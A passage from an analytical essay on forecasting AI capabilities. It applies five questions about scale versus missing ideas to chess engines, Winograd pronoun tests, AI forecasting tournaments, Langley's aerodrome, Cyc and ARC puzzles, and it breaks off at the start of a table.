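A score can also stay flat while a model improves, as happens in arithmetic when answers are marked all-or-nothing. Even people who study the curves misjudge them. Gwern expected the benefits of scale to start fading by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3, with 175 billion, stayed on the trend. A date extrapolated from the curve will also be too late if someone finds a better method.

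### 2. Does the gain survive new variants and repeated tries?

If a system's score falls sharply when someone rewords the problems or changes the numbers, the system has probably learned the test rather than the skill. Sutskever suspects that developers inadvertently cause some of this by choosing training tasks that resemble the evaluations they want to do well on. He describes asking a model to fix a bug and having it introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. A model can make these mistakes and still score well on hard programming tests.

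Failure on new tasks doesn't always mean that an idea is missing, because variety in the training data can produce general skills. Gwern cites experiments with CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. AI agents trained on hundreds of levels could solve those levels but did worse on others. Agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. Someone who tested only the agents trained on hundreds of levels might have concluded that the method could not generalise, when it just needed more levels.

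Success on variants of a problem can mislead if the variants are too similar to the originals. Changing the names in a word problem, for example, tests very little. Repeated tries also matter, because a system that succeeds half the time has the skill in some form, and developers often find it easier to make an existing skill reliable than to create a new one.

### 3. Does a proof or known mechanism limit this design at any size?

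The best example concerns the transformer, which processes its input through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer handles all the tokens at the same time, which makes training fast. But this design also means one pass through the network has the same number of consecutive steps for a long problem as for a short one.

Some problems seem to need more consecutive steps as they get longer. For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and you have a list of swaps such as "cup 2 with cup 5". A person can find where the ball ends up by following it through the swaps in order. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that anything a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve these problems if its components can check whether enough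 of their inputs are switched on. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, as they do in real transformers.

The five-cup problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹. Complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-cup problem in one pass for lists of every length. More parameters within each layer, more data and more training would not help. The limit doesn't apply to four cups or fewer, because rearrangements of so few objects have a simpler mathematical structure.

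Developers can lift the limit without changing the network by letting it write out intermediate steps. After reading the first swap, the model writes that the ball is under cup 5. That text becomes part of its input, so on the next pass it only has to work out the effect of the second swap. A list of 1,000 swaps takes at least 1,000 passes, and the number of consecutive steps now grows with the length of the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that with enough written steps, a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

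The proof of the limit was correct, but it ruled out only one way of using the model, and a simple change got around it. A forecaster who took it to mean that language models would never follow long chains of steps would have been wrong. The proof also covers lists of unlimited length, which nobody needs. A transformer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If each layer does one round, ten layers can handle 1,024 swaps and twenty can handle about a million. GPT-3 has 96 layers. In practice, one-pass models fail on much shorter lists, because training may not find a solution that exists in principle. Similarly, the 2024 proof shows that a transformer can solve these problems with written steps, but not that it will learn to.

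An informal argument that a model must fail should be trusted less than a proof. LeCun has argued that errors must build up in any model that produces text one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of avoiding such an error, and a 10,000-token answer has about one chance in 22,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and models with reasoning training often notice an error and go back. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote far more than 10,000 tokens and produced a correct proof.

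Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn on the job is a better candidate for a real limit. Developers usually fix a model's parameters after training, so its work for a customer doesn't change them, and scale alone can't alter that. But a model can reread notes from earlier work, and Amodei thinks that learning from text in the input falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. According to Zvi's summary, Amodei expects that the difference from human learning probably won't matter. It is still unclear whether notes are enough for a job that people take months to learn, so for now fixed parameters are only tentative evidence of a real limit.

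### 4. Can anyone name the missing part and show it working in a small system?

When a small version of a missing part already works, a vague gap becomes an engineering problem. Attention was at that stage when researchers used it in translation systems, a few years before the transformer appeared in 2017. Sutskever names the value function as a possible missing part of today's systems. A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well things are going, and it already works well in Go. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. In the simplest form of reasoning training, a model may take thousands of steps before a grader marks its answer, and that one mark is the only feedback on all of them. With a good value function, the model could learn after 1,000 steps that its approach was failing.

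However, the named part may not be what is missing. Sutskever himself thinks that developers could achieve the same results without value functions, "just more slowly". If so, a value function would add to effective compute, but the poor generalisation that worries him most would remain.

In Sutton's history, methods that build in human knowledge nearly always work in small systems, which is why researchers keep choosing them, but then they stop improving. A small demonstration is therefore much stronger evidence if the gain holds steady or grows as the system gets bigger.

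Finding no sign of an ability in a small system can also mislead, because some abilities appear only in larger ones. GPT-2 showed little sign of GPT-3's ability to learn from examples. In science, the right idea can even do worse than its rival at first. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's model, which had the planets moving in circles around the Sun, made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's, which put the Earth at the centre. A proposed missing idea can also seem to fit the data and still be wrong. Johannes Kepler, who later worked out the true shape of the orbits, first thought that the five regular solids fitted into the five gaps between the six known planets, one in each gap.

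### 5. Does spending compute differently move the result?

If developers get a much better result by using the same amount of compute differently, a lack of scale was not the main obstacle. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls that most people in 2017 expected general AI to come from agents trained from scratch on harder and harder tasks. Laboratories built agents that beat the best people at particular games but could do nothing else. Pretraining on large amounts of text produced much more general systems. By Gwern's figures, GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), about twice the estimated 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go. Doubling the compute can't explain why GPT-3 could write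 essays, translate and write computer code.

Forecasters can often run a small version of this test by using more compute when they run a model. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 5% of attempts, and a program can check the answers. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Without a checker, someone has to pick out the right answer from mostly wrong ones, and the extra attempts may help very little. If the model's chance on each attempt is zero, no number of attempts will produce a correct answer.

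A yes is therefore weaker evidence when the gain depends on a checker and the predicted ability won't have one. The gain may also happen only once, because after developers have moved compute from a poor use to a good one, they have to buy more to improve further.

When attempts to produce a capability fail, how strongly the failure suggests a missing idea depends on which alternatives people have tried. In 2017, a laboratory could have given its game-playing agents more games, longer training or harder opponents, found that none of these produced general ability, and concluded that a deep idea was missing. Its approach did lack an idea, but that idea was a method other researchers were already experimenting with.

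## Capabilities that more scale supplied

The five questions are useful only if answering them before the outcome was known would have led to the right prediction. Three capabilities that machines once lacked and now have allow a rough test: championship chess, working out what a pronoun refers to, and forecasting world events. In each case, well-informed people thought machines lacked some kind of understanding that more computing would not provide.

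### Chess

Early chess programmers disagreed about what their programs lacked. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* describes how some tried to make programs recognise patterns and form strategies as people do, while others used "brute force", examining possible continuations as exhaustively as they could to a certain depth. Strong players consider a few well-chosen positions, so it seemed natural that a champion program would have to do the same. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, spent years on a program meant to plan like a master. It solved some composed positions but never competed.

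Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a chess machine that relied on brute-force search. By 1980 it had special circuits that examined 160,000 positions a second, and it cost only about $17,000. That year it tied for first place at the world computer chess championship with Chaos, a program that examined only selected moves, and won the playoff. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this result perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing chess knowledge. It adds that AI researchers were still slow to accept the idea years later.

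One playoff is weak evidence, but Thompson also ran experiments, published in the early 1980s. He made copies of Belle that differed only in how far ahead they searched and had them play each other. Each extra ply (a move by one player) added roughly 200 rating points on average. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Ratings rose from 1,235 at four plies to 2,328 at nine, but the gains shrank with depth, from 335 points for the first extra ply to 120 for the last.

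In computer chess, searching one ply (one player's move) deeper took about 5.5 times as much computation. In 1983 Belle became the first machine to reach master level, with a rating of 2,250, while the best human players were rated about 2,700. A forecaster could have worked out how fast a champion machine would have to be, and roughly when it would arrive if speed doubled every two years.

| Gain per ply | Extra plies needed | Positions per second | Year |
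|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 2.25 | 7 million | 1994 |
| 120 points | 3.75 | 96 million | 2001 |

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, between those two dates. When Simon made his chess forecast, nobody had a slope to extend.

People who knew how much a program's rating rose with search depth could still be overconfident. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), Feng-hsiung Hsu and the other designers of Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second. They expected it to have a rating of about 3,400 and to beat the world champion perhaps as soon as 1992. Thompson's 200 points per ply gives that same rating, with no allowance for shrinking gains. By the same rule, Deep Blue, which examined up to 200 million positions a second, should have taken more than five of the six points against Kasparov, but it took 3.5.

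### Hardware and chess knowledge in Deep Blue

Deep Blue examined up to about 1,250 times as many positions a second as Belle, enough to search 4.2 plies (half-moves) deeper. If each ply adds 120 to 200 rating points, the extra depth would raise Belle's rating by 500 to 840 points. Kasparov was rated about 550 points above Belle, so speed alone could close all or nearly all of that gap.

But Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, who built it, report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that its circuits checked more than 8,000 features of a position, such as how exposed the king was. Grandmasters helped to prepare its openings and tune its evaluation of positions. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu say that no single factor explains the win, and that the fast search, the extra depth given to important lines and the complex evaluation were all critical.

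An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. Before the rematch, IBM roughly doubled the machine's speed and increased the number of chess features it evaluated from about 6,400. Doubling the speed should have added 50 to 80 Elo points, but the two match scores imply an improvement of about 180. Better chess knowledge may explain the rest, but twelve games are too few to rule out luck.

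Later programs needed much less hardware. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary PC, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. It examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's top speed. Better software could therefore have replaced most of IBM's special circuits, but IBM had used faster hardware to beat a world champion nine years earlier.

Here is what the five questions would have shown in 1983:

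| Question | Answer for chess in 1983 |
|---|---|
| 1. Steady gains at a payable cost? | Yes. Each ply added 120 points or more, and Belle was cheap |
| 2. Do they survive new variants and repeated tries? | Yes. Belle earned its master's rating over many games against people |
| 3. A limit at any size? | No. A fixed-depth search misses whatever comes just beyond its last move, but searching deeper moves that point back |
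| 4. A missing part that works in a small system? | No. Critics named planning and pattern recognition, but programs built on them did no better than search |
| 5. Does spending compute differently help? | Yes. Special circuits searched far faster than a general-purpose computer of similar price |

The answers supported scale quite strongly. The case was weakest on whether gains measured in games between copies of one program would hold against grandmasters. The 1997 score suggests they held only in part.

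### What "it" refers to

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense, which he developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). It consists of pairs of sentences such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People answer without effort because they know how objects fit inside containers. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences in 1972.

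Levesque and his co-authors wanted questions that were "Google-proof", meaning that a program couldn't find the answer simply by counting which words appear together. The trophy and suitcase sentences meet this condition because neither object is especially associated with "big" or "small". They rejected pairs that didn't, such as one in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program can guess that answer by linking "racing car" with "fast". They argued that to answer Google-proof questions, a system would need background knowledge about the world and some ability to reason with it.

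At first the results supported them. In a 2016 contest, the best entry got 58% on a set of similar pronoun questions, where guessing would have got about 45%. Two years later Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a simpler method. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used a language model to calculate which sentence was more probable. An ensemble of 14 models scored 63.7% on the 273 questions of the standard set. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% in February 2019, and GPT-3 reached 88.3% in 2020 without any example questions in its input, compared with more than 90% for people.

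Both models learned to resolve pronouns during pretraining, though OpenAI had not built them for that task. Levesque and his co-authors were right that simple word counts would fail, but a large network trained to predict text learns much more than word counts.

### The shortcut objection and the harder test

A rising score on the test's 273 questions doesn't prove that models gained common sense. In 2018, Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the questions could be answered by word association. Trinh and Le's ensemble scored 83.8% on those and 60.6% on the rest. OpenAI found that 132 of the test's schemas had been in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format. GPT-3 scored only 2.6 points lower on the questions that weren't in its training text, so the overlap doesn't explain most of its score.

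Yanai Elazar and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *Back to Square One* (2021). A model that always chose the trophy would get half the questions right without understanding anything. They tested models without task-specific training and gave credit only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly. Under these conditions, the popular models they tested did no better than chance.

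Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had already built a harder version, *WinoGrande* (2019), with about 44,000 questions written by crowdworkers. They used an algorithm to filter out questions that a simple classifier could answer from statistical patterns. The best model at first scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reports how models of different sizes scored on both tests when given no examples in the input.

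| Parameters | Original test | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 66.3% | 52.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 76.9% | 58.7% |
| 13 billion | 87.9% | 67.9% |
| 175 billion | 88.3% | 70.2% |

The filtering removed much of the advantage, but scores still rose with scale. When OpenAI put a few solved examples in the input, the two models in the bottom rows scored 70.0% and 77.7% on WinoGrande. The largest model had therefore gained an ability that the original prompts did not bring out, although those two rows alone could suggest that scale had stopped helping. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, but a smaller model with extra training on common-sense questions had already passed 90% in 2021.

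Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2023), which accepts that language models had beaten the test but not that they therefore had human common sense. The original claim was that a machine would need common sense to pass, so people could still disagree about whether the models had acquired it or the test had measured something narrower. A forecast about the score can be checked without settling that disagreement.

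| Question | Answer for pronouns in early 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1. Steady gains at a payable cost? | Yes, so far. Larger versions of GPT-2 did better, and larger models were affordable |
| 2. Do they survive new variants and repeated tries? | Unclear. The test was small, and some questions had shortcuts |
| 3. A limit at any size? | No proof. The argument against statistics applied to simple word counts |
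| 4. A missing part that works in a small system? | No. Researchers named stored knowledge and formal reasoning, but systems built on them had not done well |
| 5. Does spending compute differently help? | Yes. Trinh and Le's models improved when trained on text resembling the questions |

The case for scale is weaker here than it was for chess in 1983. The test had only 273 questions, so GPT-2's score had a margin of error of more than five percentage points either way. The fifth answer also makes the second more worrying, because training on text chosen to resemble a test may teach a model that particular test. A forecaster might reasonably have given scale a better than even chance without being confident. WinoGrande came out later in 2019, and its results helped answer the second question.

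### Forecasting world events

In July 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville published an essay called "Language Models Still Can't Forecast". He thought models were poor at producing original insights near the limits of human knowledge, and so might be the wrong tool for forecasting. Evidence at the time supported his view of the models that then existed. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 questions and found that they appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected models to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected them to need one or two.

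Metaculus runs the most direct comparison. In each tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers some of the same questions as the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models to research and forecast. Metaculus picks the bot team from results on other questions, so the team doesn't benefit from lucky answers on the shared ones. The Pros' forecasts are hidden from the bots. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is:

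100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last score is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
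| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%.

The bots seem to have been improving quickly, even though extending the first four scores would have predicted no progress, or even decline. According to Metaculus, one bot that kept using GPT-4o fell from 4th of 55 in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth, which suggests that the others were getting better. But the Pros had also been improving with practice as a team, and in 2025 Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions, which were hard for the bots.

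The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench showed the trend more clearly. It scores models on hundreds of new questions every two weeks, using a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported scores of 0.131 for GPT-4, 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. It found that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extrapolated linearly, that rate would bring them level with superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

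The institute announced in July 2026 that several systems had probably reached parity, four months before that central date. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. That date also looks too late, although the projection was for models with a standard prompt, not teams of the best bots. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

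### How solid the parity is

The Pros may still be better than the bots, even though the comparison found no difference. The spring interval extends to a Pro lead of almost five points, and the Pros did better on 64% of the questions. The average was close because the bots won by larger margins on the questions where they did better. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

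ForecastBench has larger problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time. Some models also had access to prediction-market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and 26 of its 122 forecasts copied them exactly. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or restate market prices. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

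The Metaculus tournaments are therefore the better evidence, and they support near-parity on questions that resolve within a few months. They provide little evidence about decades-long forecasts or the loosely defined problems that a government might bring to an adviser.

De Neufville has changed his mind, and writes in Telling the Future (2026) that the AI agents are now close to human performance. He works with Preseen, which makes one of them. He had thought forecasting depended on judgement built up by living in the world. He now thinks people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, and an agent can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

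AI may also have reached parity with human forecasters partly because people were already near the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives this about a 30% chance, and otherwise predicts that AI will move far ahead. If people are near the limit, the trend used to predict parity will flatten soon after parity.

### Better models and better tools

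A forecasting bot consists of a language model and its scaffolding, the code that searches for news, prompts the model and combines its answers. To separate the model's effect from the scaffolding's, Metaculus runs dozens of bots with the same simple prompt and different models. Until mid-2025 these simple bots were among the best, even though others had more elaborate scaffolding. One won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second in the next. By spring 2026 the best simple bot ranked 18th of 173.

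In a review of its own studies, Metaculus (2026) estimates that good scaffolding added 5 to 11 points a question in autumn 2025, while leading models improved by about 0.9 points a month. Good scaffolding was therefore worth roughly nine months of model progress. About nine months also passed between the middle of the 2025 tournament and the middle of the spring 2026 one. At 0.9 points a month, better models would account for about 8 of the 18.8 points by which the bot team narrowed the gap, leaving about 10 or 11 for scaffolding and everything else. The true division could be quite different, since the 2025 bots also had some scaffolding and the mix of questions changed.

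Scaffolding and the underlying model also depend on each other. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) stresses that scaffolding helps only on top of a leading model, and that no prompt lifts a weaker model to that level. On ForecastBench, xAI and the startup Cassi tied for second place early in 2026 with different methods. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, xAI gave a new model ordinary search tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi used older models in a pipeline of several stages, one of which compared the forecast with the market price. That stage alone improved Cassi's score by almost 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to superforecasters.

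Models need search because their training text ends before the events they have to forecast. In one live test, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. The choice of search service seems to matter little. More test-time compute helped in spring 2026, when models set to reason for longer beat their standard versions in all eight of Metaculus's comparisons. But adding bots to a team stopped helping at about ten. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

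Scale is therefore only part of the explanation, although no new theory of how to forecast was needed. Larger training runs, better algorithms and reasoning training improved the models, and hobbyists and startups added the scaffolding.

| Question | Answer for forecasting in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Steady gains at a payable cost? | Yes on ForecastBench, no on the Metaculus comparison with Pros. A forecast cost a few dollars at most |
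| 2. Do they survive new variants and repeated tries? | Yes. Every live question was new, and nobody knew the answer |
| 3. A limit at any size? | Yes, for a model without search, which can't know recent news. Search removes it |
| 4. A missing part that works in a small system? | Yes. Search and combined forecasts already worked in bots built by hobbyists |
| 5. Does spending compute differently help? | Mixed. Averaging several forecasts helped, but longer reasoning made one leading model worse |

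The disagreement in the first row would have mattered most. ForecastBench was the better guide because it compared models with a fixed standard, while the Metaculus score depended on whether bots were improving faster than the Pros. Toby Shevlane, whose company Mantic builds forecasting systems, predicted in November 2025 that within a few months such systems would no longer be clearly worse than the Pros. He was right, and anyone who doubted him because he was selling such a system could have checked his prediction against the ForecastBench trend.

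### What the three cases share

Each of the three gaps was narrowing measurably before it closed. Chess programs gained rating points as they searched deeper, language models answered more pronoun questions correctly as they grew, and newer models had lower Brier scores. These trends were a better guide to whether a gap would close than to when. Deep Thought's designers predicted a date five years too early, and the straight line through ForecastBench gave one a few months too late. These cases were chosen because the gaps closed, so they can't show how often such trends continue.

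Developers also had a cheap way to add more of what was working. Thompson could put more search into circuits, and IBM could put hundreds of chess chips into one machine. For pronouns and forecasting, the extra scale cost the people who wanted the capability almost nothing, because AI companies were already paying for larger models to sell for other purposes. When a capability needs its own costly data, such as recordings of robots handling clothes, someone has to pay for more of that data to get each improvement.

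Finally, partial success on these tasks was measurable. A chess program that searches one ply deeper wins more games even if it still loses to the champion, and Belle won tournaments 17 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A forecaster who says 70% instead of 60% scores better when the event happens. Each improvement showed up in the results, so developers knew which changes to keep. Pronoun questions measured partial success only when each sentence was scored separately. Under Elazar's rule that both answers in a pair must be right, the models of the time appeared to have learned nothing.

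## Capabilities that waited for a new idea, or still wait

Scale did much to close the gaps in chess, pronouns and forecasting, but in other cases people scaled up what they had and got stuck. These failures are hand-picked too, but they can show whether asking the five questions would have given any warning.

### Powered flight

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had better evidence for his approach than most inventors. In 1896 his unpiloted model aeroplanes flew over the Potomac River, one for 3,300 feet and another for nearly 4,700. According to Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodrome*, he believed that with enough resources he could soon build an aeroplane that could carry a pilot. The War Department gave him $50,000, and he scaled up the models to about four times their size.

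Enlarging an aircraft weakens it. If a designer makes every part four times as long, wide and thick, the weight rises 64-fold (4³) but the wing area only 16-fold (4²). Each square foot of wing must then carry four times the weight, and the stress in the wing's beams also quadruples. The curator Peter Jakab, quoted in Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, thinks Langley did not grasp how fast the loads grow.

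Langley put much of his effort into the engine. In two years his assistant, Charles Manly, raised its output from 18 horsepower to 52. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* quotes Manly saying he was prepared to risk himself with it in flight. On 7 October 1903 a catapult on a houseboat launched the full-size machine with Manly aboard, and it fell into the river. It fell in again on 8 December, after what Manly called an "extreme swaying motion", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* (2013).

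People still disagree about the cause. Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* attributes the failures to the launcher, which the machine fouled both times. NASA engineers who tested the restored wings in 1981 thought a lack of stiffness had very probably caused the collapse. Even a clean launch might not have saved Manly. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the tail gave little control over pitch, and the rudder had little effect because it was in the middle of the body.

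Two days after the first crash, a New York Times editorial guessed that engineers might need "from one million to ten million years" to build a working flying machine. The writer extrapolated from how long birds might take to evolve wings. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew 69 days later, on 17 December 1903. Their longest flight that day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, with an engine of about 12 horsepower.

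The Wrights had treated control as the main problem. In 1899 they used a kite to test a way of banking an aircraft by twisting its wings. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, so they built a small wind tunnel and measured up to 200 wing shapes. In 1902 they made hundreds of controlled flights in a new glider, and only then did they add an engine.

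| Question | Answer for Langley's design in early 1903 |
|---|---|
| 1. Steady gains at a payable cost? | No. He had the money, but each increase in size left the structure weaker for its weight |
| 2. Do they survive new variants and repeated tries? | Unclear. The models had made only a few flights, all without a pilot |
| 3. A limit at any size? | Yes. Weight grows faster than wing area, so a larger machine needs a different structure |
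| 4. A missing part that works in a small system? | Yes. A pilot could already steer and balance the Wrights' 1902 glider |
| 5. Does spending effort differently help? | Yes. The Wrights learned more from gliders and a wind tunnel than Langley did from a stronger engine |

These answers count heavily against Langley's machine but don't support the editorial. Its writer was right that the relation between weight and strength was an obstacle, but treated one bad design as evidence about every design. Wilbur Wright had lectured on the gliders in Chicago in 1901, so anyone who looked could have found the fourth answer. The missing ideas were methods. The Wrights used measurements in place of a good theory of how wings produce lift, which came later.

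### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to give a computer common sense. His earlier program Eurisko had found possibilities that people had missed, but it needed human judgement to guide it. According to PlanetKR's obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, this convinced him that no machine could be truly intelligent without common sense. His team would enter facts and rules by hand in formal logic. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of them, it would learn the rest by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments.

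Lenat had Cyc's knowledge entered by hand because, he argued, even children's encyclopedias leave out the things every reader already knows (Lenat, 1995). For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. By 2017 his team had spent about 2,000 person-years, as he had thought likely, but had entered about 24 million rules and assertions, nearly 100 times his minimum. Yuxi Liu, whose history of Cyc is quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), puts the cost at $200 million. Cyc never reached the point where it would start teaching itself, though Liu found that Lenat had repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough. Those predictions are hard to reconcile with the obituary's account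 that he knew the project might take decades or even centuries.

Cyc did find some uses. For example, the Cleveland Clinic used it to search decades of heart surgery records with questions in ordinary English. But MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that its makers declared it ready for general commercial work only in 2016.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admits that he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, thinks researchers still have to achieve what Lenat was trying to do. That view is harder to defend now that language models answer many commonsense questions of the peanut-butter kind. They learned this common sense from the sort of text that Lenat thought left it out. Writers don't state that people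 eat while awake, but their many descriptions of breakfast imply it.

Suppose a forecaster had asked the five questions in 1994, when Cyc held about a million assertions. The team could report how much they had put in, but had published no curve of Cyc's improvement at any task. That year the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited with a list of everyday questions, and Cyc could handle few of those he tried. No proof ruled the plan out. Nobody could point to a small system that learned common sense another way, because language models then usually predicted each word from the previous two. The fifth question had no answer, because nobody had spent comparable money on an alternative.

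A forecaster would have found no evidence that the turning point was coming, or of what would work instead. The forecaster would have been justified in giving Lenat's dates a low probability, but not in saying confidently that machines would never have common sense. Cyc lacked the idea of training a very large network to predict text. It also lacked scale, because the computers needed to use that idea did not exist in 1984.

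### Abstraction puzzles and the turn to reasoning training

Chollet's abstraction puzzles, known as ARC, were the best evidence that critics of scale had for five years. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers help little.

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. By 2024 developers were using roughly 70 times as much training compute, according to outside estimates for GPT-4, but GPT-4o scored only about 5%. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason, scored 75.7%. With about 172 times as much test-time compute, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, which probably helped, but not on the puzzles used for scoring.

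The puzzles' designers responded with harder versions. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. When it came out in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. The July scores in the table are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

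| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% |
| March 2026 | Best system | ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% |

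GPT-6 Astra has two scores because testers ran it in the two set-ups described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The second set-up raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and lowered the cost of the run from about $26,000 to about $19,000.

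Before the launch, the designers had guessed that people would keep one advantage, needing fewer moves to work out an unfamiliar game. But with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but not human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. The result came about six months after the scores of March 2026 and is evidence against reading those scores as a sign that a deep theory was missing.

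Reasoning training had the same effect on mathematics. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, although OpenAI had probably built o1 on a pretrained model of similar size. Patel recalls that in 2023 people complained that a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. The Navier–Stokes proof came three years later. Patel also points out that developers first got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple programming, and that the models then became useful in many other fields.

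A forecaster in the middle of 2024 could have seen some of this coming.

| Question | Answer for ARC in mid-2024 |
|---|---|
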